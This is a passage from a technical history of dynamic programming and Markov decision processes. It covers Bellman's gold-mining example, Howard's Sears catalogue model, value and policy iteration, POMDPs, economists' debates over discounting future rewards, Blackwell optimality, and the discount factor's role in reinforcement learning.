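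Policies also gave Bellman a new way to calculate. The obvious way to solve a functional equation is to guess the function f, put the guess into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. Bellman and Lehman proved that this converges. In the example, where the survival probability is never above 0.9, each round shrinks the largest possible error by at least a tenth. But the estimates can approach the answer from above or below, and there may be no policy that produces the guessed f.

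The alternative, which Bellman called approximation in policy space, is to start by guessing a policy. Suppose the owner first guesses always to work B, which is worth 82.4 units. The owner then checks whether a different first move, followed by the original policy, would be better, and finds that working A once and then B for ever is worth 0.9 × (20 + 82.4), or 92.1. Repeating the step moves the estimate towards 105 and never lowers it. Klein adds that the method is attractive in practice because people with experience of a problem can usually suggest a sensible policy more easily than a sensible value function, and because the Air Force wanted to know what to do more than it wanted to know the expected damage.

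### The curse of dimensionality

In the opening chapter of *Dynamic Programming* (1957), Bellman explains that the method takes less work than searching through complete lists of decisions because it embeds one problem in a family of similar problems. A planner who wants the best decision for 100 and 200 units also solves the problem for every other pair of amounts, but works with functions of far fewer variables.

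Dynamic programming requires a table with a value for every state, and the number of states grows very quickly with the number of quantities that describe a state. Suppose the owner records the gold in each mine on a scale of 100 levels. Two mines have 100 × 100 = 10,000 states, three have a million, and ten have 10²⁰, which is about as many as backgammon has and too many for an exact solution. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Faster computers help little, because a computer 100 times as fast can handle only one more mine in the same time.

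Some problems have a structure that makes the table unnecessary. An owner with ten separate mines can calculate the rule's ten figures and work the mine with the highest, without knowing f for any state. Bellman hoped to find more rules like this, and Klein notes that he cared more about the structure of good policies than about numerical answers. Karlin and Shapiro's counterexample weakened that hope by showing that a modest change to the choices could destroy the structure and leave the planner with the table.

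### A doubtful story about the name

Bellman's memoir also gives a popular explanation of the name "dynamic programming". He writes that he chose it at RAND in the autumn of 1950 to protect his work from Secretary of Defense Wilson, who had a "pathological fear and hatred" of the word "research" and presumably disliked "mathematical" too. "Dynamic" suggested change over time and, he claimed, could not be used as an insult, so the name was "something not even a Congressman could object to".

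The dates do not fit, because Charles Wilson became Secretary of Defense in January 1953, after Bellman had published *On the Theory of Dynamic Programming* in 1952. Even 1950 may be too early for the name, because Klein treats a 1951 RAND memorandum as describing the method before it had one.

The political part of the story is more believable. Bellman says that "planning" was a bad word "for various reasons", and Klein points out that many Americans associated government planning with fascism and communism. "Programming" was a safe substitute because the armed forces already used it for drawing up plans and schedules. It did not yet mean writing computer code. In the preface to the 1957 book, Bellman gives a different reason: he found "multi-stage decision processes" formidable and wanted something shorter. Most likely he remembered a real need for caution but, three decades later, misremembered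 which official had made it necessary.

### What control theory presupposes

By about 1954 Bellman could solve some control problems and some problems involving chance, and he began to question the assumptions behind his equations. In the memoir he lists what people take for granted when they apply the calculus of variations to control:

- They understand cause and effect, so they know what each action will do.
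- They know the objective.
- They know how long the process will last.
- They know what to observe, and can measure the state as accurately as they like.

In the real world, he wrote, "none of these assumptions are uniformly valid".

He was criticizing the older technique, but the gold-mining equation requires much the same information. The owner must know the survival probabilities, want only gold, and know whether the machine will be used twice or many times and how much gold is left in each mine. Each of these was harder for bomber planners, who had to use calculations to estimate the chance of reaching a target, agree on a measure of damage, decide how many strikes to plan for, and find out after each strike what was still standing.

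Bellman proposed to relax the assumptions in stages. He began with what he called well-behaved uncertainty, in which events are random but their probabilities are known, and the planner aims to maximize an expected value. This weakens the first assumption, since the planner needs to know only the odds of each outcome, but leaves the second unchanged. When asked why mathematics and computers could not solve the serious problems of society, Bellman answered that we do not understand the consequences of our decisions, and "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise".

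## Markov decision processes as planning tools, 1953–1980

The owner in Bellman's gold-mining puzzle faced chance but no opponent. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician then at Princeton, added an opponent in *Stochastic Games* (1953), which describes two players who move together through a set of states. In each state, the players choose actions simultaneously. Their actions determine how much the second player pays the first and the probabilities of the next state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game.

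Shapley also required every pair of actions to carry some chance, at least s, of ending the game. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, shows why this matters: if no single payment exceeds M, the expected total cannot exceed M/s. The value of starting in state k then satisfies

v(k) = val [ a(k, i, j) + Σ<sub>l</sub> p(l | k, i, j) v(l) ]

Here i and j are the two players' actions, a is the payment, and "val" is the most the first player can guarantee on average, whatever the second player does. The equation has the same form as Bellman's, except that "val" replaces the maximum.

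Optimal strategies in Shapley's games depend only on the current state, but they may have to be random, whereas a planner without an opponent does not need to randomize. Suppose a smuggler picks one of two coves each night and a patrol watches one of them. If they pick different coves, the smuggler gains 10 and the game ends with probability 0.1. If they pick the same cove, the smuggler gains nothing and the game ends with probability 0.5. A smuggler who always uses the north cove gains nothing once the patrol knows it. If the smuggler tosses a coin every night instead, the expected total gain v satisfies v = ½(0.5v) + ½(10 + 0.9v), which gives about 16.7.

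If the patrol has only one possible action, "val" becomes "max" and the smuggler faces a Markov decision process. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, which extends Shapley's model to games that never end, points out this special case. In Shapley's model, the chance that the game ends discounts later payoffs, as the risk of a breakdown does in the gold mines, so the workshop's γ of 0.9 could also represent a 10 per cent chance each period that the workshop closes for good.

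The one-player model gets its name from Bellman's *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957), which studies the highest expected undiscounted total a planner can reach with N stages left. Bellman wanted to know how that total behaves as N grows, a question that came from an equipment replacement problem his colleague Stuart Dreyfus had worked on. In the workshop, a good machine is worth 22.5 with three periods left, 28.75 with four, 34.6 with five and 40.7 with six. The total grows without limit, but the amount added by each extra period settles at 6, the average reward per period under the repair policy.

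### The Sears catalogue

At about the same time, Ronald Howard, a doctoral student, was working on how the retailer Sears, Roebuck should choose which customers received its catalogues. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little was advising Sears on the problem. Howard described the work in 1978, and a journal reprinted his account as Howard (2002), *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes*.

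The Sears model sorted customers into about 50 states, and a customer could move between states each season. The reward was the marginal profit from that season's transition, less the cost of the catalogues Sears had mailed. The transition probabilities came from special runs of the Addressograph system, which printed addresses from metal plates. Howard thought the approach would have been impossible without those records.

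He computed the best policy under both discounting and the average-reward criterion. It differed from Sears's existing policy and did not maximize the immediate return from each mailing, because a catalogue that loses money this season can still be worth sending if it moves the customer into a more profitable state. The model predicted that the catalogue operation's profits would rise by a few per cent, or several million dollars a year. Sears first tried the policy on its "test index", a selected group of customers whose purchases it monitored closely, and later applied it to everyone. Howard reports that the results closely matched the predictions.

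This strong praise rests on the recollection of the person who built the model, and no published figures support it. The work was confidential. When someone asked in 1978 whether the data were still available, Howard supposed they were buried in the two companies' archives. Howard (1960) presented his method in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, which illustrates it with taxicabs, baseball and car replacement instead. He later wondered whether the real example would have done more to encourage applications.

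### Value iteration

Howard solved the Sears problem by *value iteration*, the repeated guessing of values that Bellman and Lehman had applied to the gold mines. For the workshop at γ = 0.9, starting from a guess of zero for both states, this gives:

| Round | Good machine | Worn machine | Best when worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.0 | run |
| 2 | 16.3 | 7.6 | run |
| 3 | 20.8 | 12.7 | repair |
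| 10 | 42.7 | 34.4 | repair |
| 50 | 62.5 | 54.2 | repair |
| Limit | 62.8 | 54.5 | repair |

The guesses converge because each round shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of guesses to at most γ times its previous size. Suppose the two sets differ by at most d in any state. For a given action, the immediate rewards are identical and the future terms are averages of the guessed values, multiplied by γ, so the two totals differ by at most γd. Since this is true of every action, the largest totals also differ by at most γd. Mathematicians call an operation that shrinks gaps in this way a *contraction*.

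A round leaves the true value function unchanged, so each round reduces the error in any other guess to at most γ times its previous size. The solution is unique because the gap between any two solutions would be at most γ times itself, which is possible only if the gap is zero. Shapley had used the same argument for his games, with 1 − s in place of γ.

The argument also shows how slow the method can be. At γ = 0.9, seven rounds are enough to halve the error, but at γ = 0.99 it can take 69. In the workshop example, the right policy appears in the third round, while the values are still about 42 too low. Later rounds refine the values without changing the policy. Every round took time and money on the vacuum-tube computers that Howard used, and he came to suspect that there was a way to find the policy directly.

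### Policy iteration

He worked on the idea for about six months under his adviser, George Kimball, and developed *policy iteration*, which alternates between two steps. The analyst calculates the exact value of the current policy, then looks in every state for an action that would do better if taken once before returning to that policy.

Suppose the workshop starts by never repairing, which makes a good machine worth 50.9 and a worn one 40. Now consider repairing a worn machine once and never again:

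−2 + 0.9 × 50.9 = 43.8

This is more than 40, so the analyst switches to repairing, which raises the two values to 62.8 and 54.5. Running a worn machine even once would now be worse than repairing it, so the policy stays the same and the procedure stops after two evaluations.

Repairing the machine once was worth only 43.8, but repairing it whenever it was worn was worth 54.5. If one repair followed by the old policy beats the old policy alone, then repairing the machine the next time it is worn raises the total again, and so does each later repair. Each new policy is therefore at least as good as the last in every state and better in some. The procedure can never return to a policy it has left, and there are finitely many policies, so it must stop. When it does, no other action improves on the current one in any state, so the policy's values satisfy the Bellman equation with the maximum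 over actions, which only the optimal values satisfy.

With 50 states and two actions in each, there are about 10¹⁵ policies, but policy iteration usually needs only a few rounds. Each policy evaluation, however, requires solving 50 equations in 50 unknowns.

Bellman had already published a way to improve a guessed policy. When asked about this in 1978, Howard said he had not known of it and was already writing his thesis in 1957, although Kimball might have known of it and influenced him indirectly.

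The economist Alan Manne and, separately, d'Epenoux found around 1960 that *linear programming* could solve the same problems. This is a general method for minimizing or maximizing a weighted sum subject to limits that are themselves weighted sums. For the workshop, the program looks for the smallest total V(good) + V(worn) such that each state's value is at least what any action there would yield:

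V(good) ≥ 10 + 0.45 V(good) + 0.45 V(worn)

V(worn) ≥ 4 + 0.9 V(worn)

V(worn) ≥ −2 + 0.9 V(good)

The answer is again 62.8 and 54.5. An equivalent version of the program has a variable for how often the planner uses each action in each state, which makes it easy to add a limit, such as a cap on the expected number of repairs.

### When the planner cannot see the state

All these methods produce a rule of the form "when the machine is worn, repair it", which a manager cannot apply without knowing whether the machine is worn. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) covers this case. The states, transitions and rewards are as before, but the planner sees only a signal whose probability depends on the state. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, adapts Howard's image of the process as a frog jumping between lily pads. In a POMDP, fog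 covers the pond and the frog is no longer sure which pad it is on.

Monahan credits Drake with the first explicit model of this kind. In 1965 the Swedish control engineer Karl Åström showed how to handle such problems by replacing the hidden state with the planner's probabilities for it. The planner updates these probabilities, now called the *belief state*, by Bayes's rule after each action and signal. They contain all the past information relevant to the next decision, so the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with beliefs as its states. Wald's inspector, who tracked the probability that a lot was bad, was already solving a special case.

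Suppose the workshop's manager cannot see the machine's condition, and the accounts arrive too late to reveal it. At the end of each period of running, the manager examines a test piece, which is flawed with probability 0.1 if the machine is now good and 0.4 if it is now worn. Repairing a machine that turns out to be good still costs 2 and a period's work. Let b be the probability that the machine is worn. Just after a repair b is 0. One period of running raises it to 0.5 before the test, and the result then moves it:

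Flawed piece: b = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8

Sound piece: b = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

At γ = 0.9 the best policy is to repair when b exceeds about 0.84. A flawed piece after the first period is therefore not quite enough to justify a repair. If the first piece is sound and the second flawed, b reaches 0.90 and the manager should repair, because the machine has had longer to wear out. Five sound pieces in a row also lead to a repair, since by then b is 0.87. A newly repaired machine is worth 57.1 under this policy, compared with 62.8 when its condition is visible, so a perfect gauge would be worth up to 5.7 to the workshop at that point.

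A single threshold works here, but Monahan warns that simple rules of this kind usually fail when observation is imperfect, even in some models with two states. Imperfect observation also makes the calculation much harder, because b can take any value between 0 and 1, so a table with one row per state is no longer possible. In 1973 Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik showed how to do the calculation for problems with a fixed number of stages. A complete plan, saying what to do now and after each possible signal, has an expected value that is a straight-line function of b. The best attainable value at each b is given by the highest of these lines, and a computer can store the lines as a finite list. The list may still be long, because with two actions and two signals there are 8 possible plans for two stages, 128 for three and 32,768 for four, although many of them are never best and can be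 dropped.

The manager still has to know the chances of wear and of a flawed piece. As Monahan notes, only the present state is unknown in a POMDP. Problems with unknown transition probabilities belonged to a separate literature.

### How much organisations used it

By 1978 Howard thought that Markov decision processes had become mainly "the province of mathematicians". He felt "a sense of loss" that such a useful model was not more widely used. The only other significant application he knew of concerned metals futures, and it was confidential too. He thought that people with suitable problems did not know the models well enough to apply them, and that experts in the models seldom met practical problems.

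In 1985 the British operations researcher D. J. White published *Real Applications of Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of work that organisations had implemented or that had influenced their decisions. He found few implementations, but a growing effort to model problems this way. Surveys like his probably miss some successes. Howard pointed out that firms keep their best ideas to themselves and give their analysts little reason to publish, and that most journal editors are academics who cannot judge applied work. Before 1978, any survey of published work would have missed the Sears study.

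Secrecy is unlikely to explain everything, however, since Rust could still find few applications in 2018. He considers three explanations. Firms may have found nearly optimal rules by trial and error and not need the calculation. They may be making worse decisions than they could because they do not know the method or cannot set up the problem. Or real problems may be too large and complicated for anyone to model closely. Rust favours the second and third explanations. He adds that if problems are too complex for anyone to find the best policy, firms cannot learn it from experience either.

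Rust stresses that many real decisions are too fuzzy to write down as states and rewards. The method does better on narrower tasks, such as finding the fastest route for a driver or recommending prices. He expects its use to grow with computing power. Howard had also become more hopeful, writing in 2002 that a modern database could instantly produce the transition probabilities that had once taken so much labour.

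### The catalogue problem again

Estimating those probabilities remained difficult even when data were plentiful, as a later attempt at Howard's own problem shows. In *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies* (2006), Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis worked with a company that sold women's clothing by catalogue and had records on about 1.73 million customers. They described each customer by 13 variables, such as the time since the last purchase and the number of catalogues received recently, and grouped active customers into 500 states. For each state, they calculated the average profit and the frequency of each transition directly from the records, separately for customers who had been sent a catalogue and those who had not. They then used these estimates to run policy iteration.

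The calculated policy depended heavily on the discount rate. At an interest rate of 15 per cent a month, the policy was to mail to 21 per cent of active customers on each date. At 0.87 per cent a month, or about 10 per cent a year, it was to mail to 76 per cent. The company had been mailing to 59 per cent.

The estimates also tended to be too optimistic. Policy iteration chooses whichever action looks better, so it favours actions that happened to do well in the sample. With a model based on 100,000 customers and the lowest interest rate, the new policy seemed to be worth $275 per customer. After Simester and colleagues used customers they had held back to correct for errors in the estimates, the figure fell to $235, compared with about $140 for the existing policy.

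They then ran a randomized test with 60,000 customers who had bought something in the previous three years. For six months and 12 mailing dates, the new policy decided who in the treatment group received a catalogue, and the company's usual policy decided for the control group. At the company's suggestion the researchers used an interest rate of 3 per cent a month. The table gives the difference between the new policy and the old one:

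| Customers' value at the start | Six-month profit, predicted | Six-month profit, observed | Profit plus estimated future value, predicted | Profit plus estimated future value, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −56% | −96% | +11% | +7% |
| Moderate | −2% | 0% | +5% | +10% |
| High | 0% | −26% | +3% | −16% |

No group earned the company more money during the test. The gains for low-value and moderate-value customers consist entirely of what those customers are expected to spend afterwards, which was estimated from the value function rather than measured from later sales. The gains may still be real, because a policy that invests in customers should cost money at first, and the model had predicted a loss on the low-value group. But six months of data could not confirm that the investment would pay off.

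The failure with the best customers has a clearer cause. The company had mailed to them over 85 per cent of the time, and almost all the exceptions fell on nine of the 108 mailing dates in the records, so the records had too little evidence of what happens when such a customer gets no catalogue. The new policy withheld catalogues from many of them. But the results improved during the test. In the last four weeks, the treatment group received 20 per cent fewer catalogues and produced 2 per cent more gross profit, before mailing costs.

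Past decisions can also mislead the analyst through what Sun (2003), in *Constructing Learning Models from Data*, calls attribution error. Suppose staff had decided who should get a catalogue using something missing from the model's states, such as a customer's letters. Customers who received one would then differ from those who did not, and the calculation would attribute the effects of that difference to the catalogue. Collecting new data under the improved policy may not help, because Sun shows that a poor policy can generate data that make it look optimal.

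After the test, the company was keen to use the model for its less valuable customers but kept its old policy for the most valuable ones. It could do this because the model had only ever made recommendations. The reward was the company's own profit, and its managers had suggested the interest rate. The researchers chose the states and estimated the transitions. The company's staff carried out the policy, could see from the accounts that it was losing money on the best customers, and had the authority to stop using it.

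## How future rewards came to be discounted

The clothing company's managers could suggest an interest rate for the mailing model because its rewards were dollars, and anyone who can lend money would rather have a dollar now than a dollar next year. Whether satisfaction now is worth more than the same satisfaction next year is a separate question, which economists were arguing about decades before Markov decision processes were named.

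### Ramsey's objection

The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey wanted to know how much of its income a nation should save. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he assumed that enjoyments at different times can be added up, and refused to give later ones less weight. He called discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination.

Without discounting, the enjoyment of a nation that lasts for ever adds up to infinity under almost any plan, so the totals cannot rank the plans. Ramsey avoided this by supposing that there is a highest attainable rate of enjoyment, B, which he named Bliss. He then minimized the total amount by which enjoyment falls short of B. That total can be finite if the nation saves enough to reach Bliss or get ever closer to it. The best plan obeys a simple rule:

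rate of saving × marginal utility of spending = B − present rate of enjoyment

Ramsey illustrated the rule with a family that has £500 a year and a Bliss level of 8 units of utility a year. If the family spends £200 and saves £300, it enjoys 3 units a year, and spending an extra pound would add about 1/60 of a unit. Spending that pound would also delay the family's progress by 1/300 of a year, during which it would be 5 units a year short of Bliss. The delay therefore loses the family 5/300 of a unit, or 1/60, which cancels the gain. Ramsey admitted that three-fifths of income was far more than anyone would normally suggest saving.

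His method also leaves many plans unranked. A nation's shortfall is infinite whether it stays one unit or two units below Bliss forever.

Later in the paper Ramsey did allow for discounting, but only at a constant rate. If people in his day applied a higher rate to the next fifty years than to the years after, they would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, while the people alive in 2000 would compare the same enjoyments at the higher one. He concluded that successive generations could share one system of preferences only if the rate never varied.

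Ramsey may have held a different view about his own life. In an earlier after-dinner talk, he said that the eventual death of the world had almost no present value at compound discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favours the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that Ramsey was using his personal discount rate in the talk and a rate for public policy in the paper.

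### Samuelson's measuring device

The formula that reinforcement learning uses for the return first became standard in economics through Paul Samuelson's *A Note on Measurement of Utility* (1937). A person's utility from consuming c₀ now, c₁ next year and so on is

u(c₀) + γu(c₁) + γ²u(c₂) + …

Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson was mainly interested in measuring utility and that the theory of choice over time came out of the attempt. He imagined giving someone a sum of money to spend over a fixed period and watching how the spending pattern changed with the interest rate. If the person maximizes the sum above, then at an interest rate r

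u′(c₀) = γ(1 + r) u′(c₁)

where u′ is the utility of a little more consumption. An observer who finds the interest rate at which the person spends evenly can work out γ, because the two marginal utilities are then equal and γ must be 1/(1 + r). At other interest rates the uneven spending reveals how u′ changes with consumption.

All of this assumes that the person maximizes such a sum, an assumption Samuelson called arbitrary. He also denied any connection between the utility he was measuring and welfare. He offered a tentative description of behaviour and gave no advice about how much the future ought to count.

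### Why the weights are exponential

Ramsey had given his reason for a constant rate in a few lines, and the American economist Robert Strotz worked out the problem in full in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). Strotz considers a person who makes the best plan for the future and is free to reconsider it later. Even if everything turns out as expected, the person will generally abandon the plan.

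Let w(d) be the weight of a reward d steps away. Today, the weight of a reward at step 6 relative to one at step 5 is w(6)/w(5). One step later, the relative weight of the same two rewards is w(5)/w(4). The person will keep to every plan only if such ratios are all equal, which means that each extra step of delay multiplies the weight by the same number:

w(d) = γ<sup>d</sup>

Otherwise, the workshop manager may not follow through on a plan. With γ = 0.9, repairing a worn machine gives up 6 now and raises the next period's starting value by 8.3, which is worth 7.5 today, so the manager should repair. Now suppose the manager halves the weight of every future reward but keeps the present at full weight. The gain from repairing today falls to about 3.7, so the manager runs the machine. A repair in the next period still looks worthwhile, because its loss and its gain are both in the future and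 so are both halved. The manager plans to repair then, but when the next period comes, makes the same calculation and puts it off again.

Strotz described two ways to deal with such a conflict. People can commit themselves in advance, as he did by taking his salary over twelve months instead of nine and giving up the interest. Or they can anticipate their later choices and pick the best plan they will actually follow. He thought commitment was fairly rare because people who are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities want to keep their options open.

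Bellman's principle of optimality relies on replacing a poor continuation with the best one, which works only if the planner ranks continuations the same way now as when they begin. With the manager's halved weights, the continuation that looks best today includes a repair that the manager will reject tomorrow.

Strotz, however, found no reason to think that people naturally discount exponentially. He supposed that most are born overvaluing the near future and learn consistency from parents and social pressure. His result applies only when the weight given to a future reward depends on its delay. Someone who looks forward to champagne on a birthday may give weight to the date itself, and that weight need not change as the date approaches.

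### Koopmans's axioms

Tjalling Koopmans, a Dutch-American economist, started from preferences instead of a formula. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, considers infinite consumption programmes (c₁, c₂, c₃, …) and asks what follows if a utility function U over them meets a few simple conditions. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* sets out five:

| Axiom | Requirement |
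|---|---|
| Continuity | A slight change to a programme does not change its utility drastically. |
| Sensitivity | Some change to first-period consumption alone makes a difference. |
| Non-complementarity | The ranking of first-period consumption does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows does not depend on first-period consumption. |
| Stationarity | If two programmes begin with the same consumption, removing that period and moving everything else forward leaves their ranking unchanged. |
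| Boundedness | Some programme is at least as good as all others, and some programme is at least as bad. |

Suppose two futures have equal utility when they start today. By stationarity they are still equally good if the same first period comes before both. The utility of a whole programme therefore depends on its future only through the utility that this future would have if it started now. By non-complementarity, first-period consumption also enters through a single number, u(c₁). So

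U(c₁, c₂, c₃, …) = W( u(c₁), U(c₂, c₃, …) )

where the function W, called the *aggregator*, combines the present with the utility of everything later. Economists call a utility function of this kind *recursive*.

A discounted sum is the special case W(u, U) = u + γU. An example that Koopmans developed with Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson, which *Thompson Aggregators* (2018) gives alongside it, has a different form. In simplified notation, with x for the enjoyment of present consumption and y for the utility of everything later, it is

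W(x, y) = δ ln(1 + x + y)

With this aggregator, an extra unit of enjoyment tomorrow counts δ/(1 + x₂ + y₃) times as much as one today, where x₂ is tomorrow's enjoyment and y₃ is the utility of everything after it. If δ is 0.9 and both x₂ and y₃ are zero, this weight is 0.9. If y₃ rises to 1, the weight falls to 0.45. This person becomes less patient as the distant future improves, which is impossible with a fixed γ.

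Koopmans needed another condition to rule out such preferences. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, state it as the requirement that later consumption not affect trade-offs between the first two periods. Stationarity extends this independence to later periods, so the utility of a programme becomes a sum u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + u₃(c₃) + …. Stationarity also requires that removing the first period leave rankings unchanged. This is possible only if each function in the sum is the same multiple, γ, of the one before, which gives Samuelson's formula.

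The axioms also require γ to be below 1 in a discounted sum. If raising consumption from low to high added the same amount to utility in every period, raising it in enough periods would push the total above any bound, which the axioms don't allow. Koopmans derived impatience without assuming that utility is a sum, but only for certain broad classes of programme.

This answers Ramsey, though not decisively. The HET Website argues that without discounting, a planner could justify destroying one generation for tiny gains to every later generation, since the gains never stop adding up. Discounting prevents that, but it also lets a planner ignore severe harm that comes late enough. Koopmans showed that certain conditions on preferences lead to discounting, but someone who agrees with Ramsey can reject one of those conditions. An obvious one to reject is the requirement that every infinite programme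 be ranked by a single bounded number.

Koopmans applied his axioms to all possible programmes without noticing how restrictive this was. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that it rules out every unbounded utility function. They instead apply the axioms only to programmes whose remote future has little effect on preference. If consumption can grow without limit, future utility must then be discounted faster than it grows. If utility grows by 5 per cent a period, for example, the discount factor γ must be below about 0.95.

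The recursive form is enough for a version of the Bellman equation, because a planner can still combine the present reward with the value of the next state. Assuming that the two are added is an extra step. According to Becker and Boyd's survey of recursive utility, this assumption dominated research on economic dynamics because it simplified the mathematics, and economists set aside the question of whether it was plausible. QuantEcon's *Nonlinear Valuation*, a chapter of a text on dynamic programming, reports that researchers in economics, finance and computer science increasingly use the more general recursive approach.

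### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Stationarity of preference is different from stationarity of a process, which concerns transition probabilities and rewards. It is also different from keeping to one's plans, and Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates the two with an experiment on economics students in Vancouver.

In the version with the larger stakes, each student chose between $100 at one date and a varying amount, from $99 to $110, a week later. The choices show the smallest later payment that the student would accept:

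- *a*, when the student is asked today about $100 today
- *b*, when the student is asked today about $100 in four weeks
- *c*, when the student is asked again four weeks later about $100 on that day

Preferences are *stationary* if a = b, so that only the gap between the payments matters. They are *time invariant* if a = c, so that the student answers the same question the same way at a later date. They are *time consistent* if b = c, so that the student sticks to the earlier choice. Any two of these equalities imply the third, and Halevy proves that this holds for preferences in general.

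At least half of the students were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students also had stationary preferences. These students changed their answers because their preferences had changed by the later date, perhaps due to a need for cash. A bias towards immediate payment cannot explain that change. The pattern held in both the main experiment, with 117 students, and a second one that changed the incentives, with 59, though both samples were small.

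An argument for consistency therefore does not by itself justify a fixed γ. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sees some intuitive appeal in time consistency and none in stationarity. Strotz's birthday drinker, who prefers to drink champagne on one particular date, can be consistent without having stationary preferences. An agent that maximizes a discounted sum with a fixed γ has all three properties.

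### Interest, average reward and Blackwell optimality

Operations researchers mostly avoided these debates because their discount factor had a practical meaning. If money earns interest at a rate r per period, then γ = 1/(1 + r), so a γ of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11 per cent. γ can also be the probability that the process continues, as in Shapley's games.

Neither meaning justifies much discounting when decisions are frequent. A shop that reviews its stock every night and pays 10 per cent interest a year has a nightly γ of about 0.9997 and an effective horizon of over ten years. Discounting then does little except keep the sum of rewards finite, so the average-reward criterion is a natural alternative.

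In the workshop, the repair policy averages 6 per period, because a typical cycle of two good periods and one repair earns 18, and never repairing averages 4. The average-reward counterpart of the Bellman equation is

g + h(s) = max<sub>a</sub> [ r(s, a) + Σ<sub>s′</sub> p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ]

Here g is the best average reward, and differences in h measure the lasting advantage of starting in one state instead of another. With g = 6, the equation for a worn machine under repair is 6 + h(worn) = −2 + h(good), so a good machine is worth 8 more than a worn one. Running the worn machine for one more period earns 4 instead of the average of 6 and leaves it worn, for a loss of 2.

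Value iteration needs care here because undiscounted totals grow without limit. Hordijk and Tijms (1975), in *A Modified Form of the Iterative Method of Dynamic Programming*, gave a version that produces upper and lower bounds on the best average reward. They assumed that this average does not depend on the starting state, which is false if an early mistake can ruin the process for good.

The average-reward criterion also gives no weight to temporary gains or losses. A manager who leaves the machine worn for ten years and then starts repairing it gets the same long-run average reward as one who repairs it from the start. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), Blackwell found a stricter criterion by treating the undiscounted problem as the limit of discounted ones. A policy is now called *Blackwell optimal* if it is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy also has the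 best average reward, but it would not delay repairs for ten years.

With finitely many states and actions, a Blackwell optimal policy always exists. The value of a policy from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The values of two policies are therefore either identical or cross only finitely many times as γ rises toward 1, and their ranking stays the same after the last crossing.

For the workshop, the crossing is easy to find. Under the policy of never repairing, a good machine is worth 6/(1 − γ/2) more than a worn one, because it earns 6 more per period for as long as it stays good. A repair sacrifices 6 now to gain that advantage one period later, so it pays if

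6γ / (1 − γ/2) > 6

which simplifies to γ > 2/3. Always repairing is therefore Blackwell optimal.

Blackwell's theorem does not establish how close to 1 γ must be. Sladký, in *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards*, notes that the original proof showed only that a suitable policy exists. If a repair cost 7 instead of 2, repairing would still earn more on average, at 4.33 per period against 4, but the value of γ above which repairing is the better choice would rise to about 0.957. A planner who chose 0.95 as a convenient number close to 1 would then never repair the machine.

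### A setting on the learning algorithm

In reinforcement learning, the designer usually chooses γ, often without basing it on an interest rate or a chance of closure. A well-known example is DQN, a system from the company DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games from the screen. Its designers set γ to 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 decisions. DQN made 15 decisions a second, so this horizon covers less than seven seconds of play. A point scored a minute later has about 1/8,500 of the weight of an immediate one.

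Such a system can still pursue a reward more than seven seconds away. If nothing nearer competes with that reward, a policy that reaches it has a higher return than one that doesn't. Problems arise when a small immediate gain competes with a large later one, or when the later reward has so little weight that errors in the estimates hide it. DeepMind also reported DQN's results as game scores, which count late points as much as early ones, so training maximized a different quantity from the one people used to judge the result.

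Designers have good reasons to accept the difference. A lower γ makes the return much easier to estimate from a few trials. If each reward includes independent random noise of the same size, the variance of the return is proportional to 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. A lower γ also lets value iteration converge in fewer rounds.

A lower γ can even produce a better policy by the designer's own long-term standard. Nan Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that when a planner has estimated the transition probabilities from little data, a shorter horizon can give better results because errors in the model have less time to build up. On this view, γ is a tool for learning from limited data, and its best value may change as more data comes in.

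When γ is close to 1, the difference between two states' values can be small compared with the values themselves. In the workshop at γ = 0.99, a good machine is worth about 603 and a worn one about 595. Both are close to 600, the average reward of 6 multiplied by the effective horizon of 100. The decision depends on the difference of 8, and if a learning system estimates the two values separately, its errors can easily be larger than that.

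One remedy is to learn the average reward separately, as Anton Schwartz did in 1993 with R-learning. It estimates the average reward per step, then learns how much each action raises or lowers later rewards relative to that average. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, combines an adjustment for the average with discounting, aiming for policies close to Blackwell optimality. In *Reward Centering* (2024), Abhishek Naik and colleagues likewise proposed subtracting an estimate of the average from every reward. In 2025, Jacob Adamczyk and colleagues adapted soft actor-critic, a common method for simulated robots, to use average reward without discounting.

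### Does γ matter in a task that never ends?

Naik and others had earlier made a more radical objection in their 2019 paper *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. The paper concerns continuing tasks, which have no natural end, and systems too large to store a separate value for each state.

In a small problem, one policy is best from every state, so nobody has to decide which states matter most. A large system has to use approximations, and improving its behaviour in some states may make it worse in others. Comparing policies then requires a single score for each. A natural choice is the average of a policy's discounted values, weighting each state by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run. Call this score J. Averaging the Bellman equation for the policy over those states gives

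J = g + γJ, and therefore J = g/(1 − γ)

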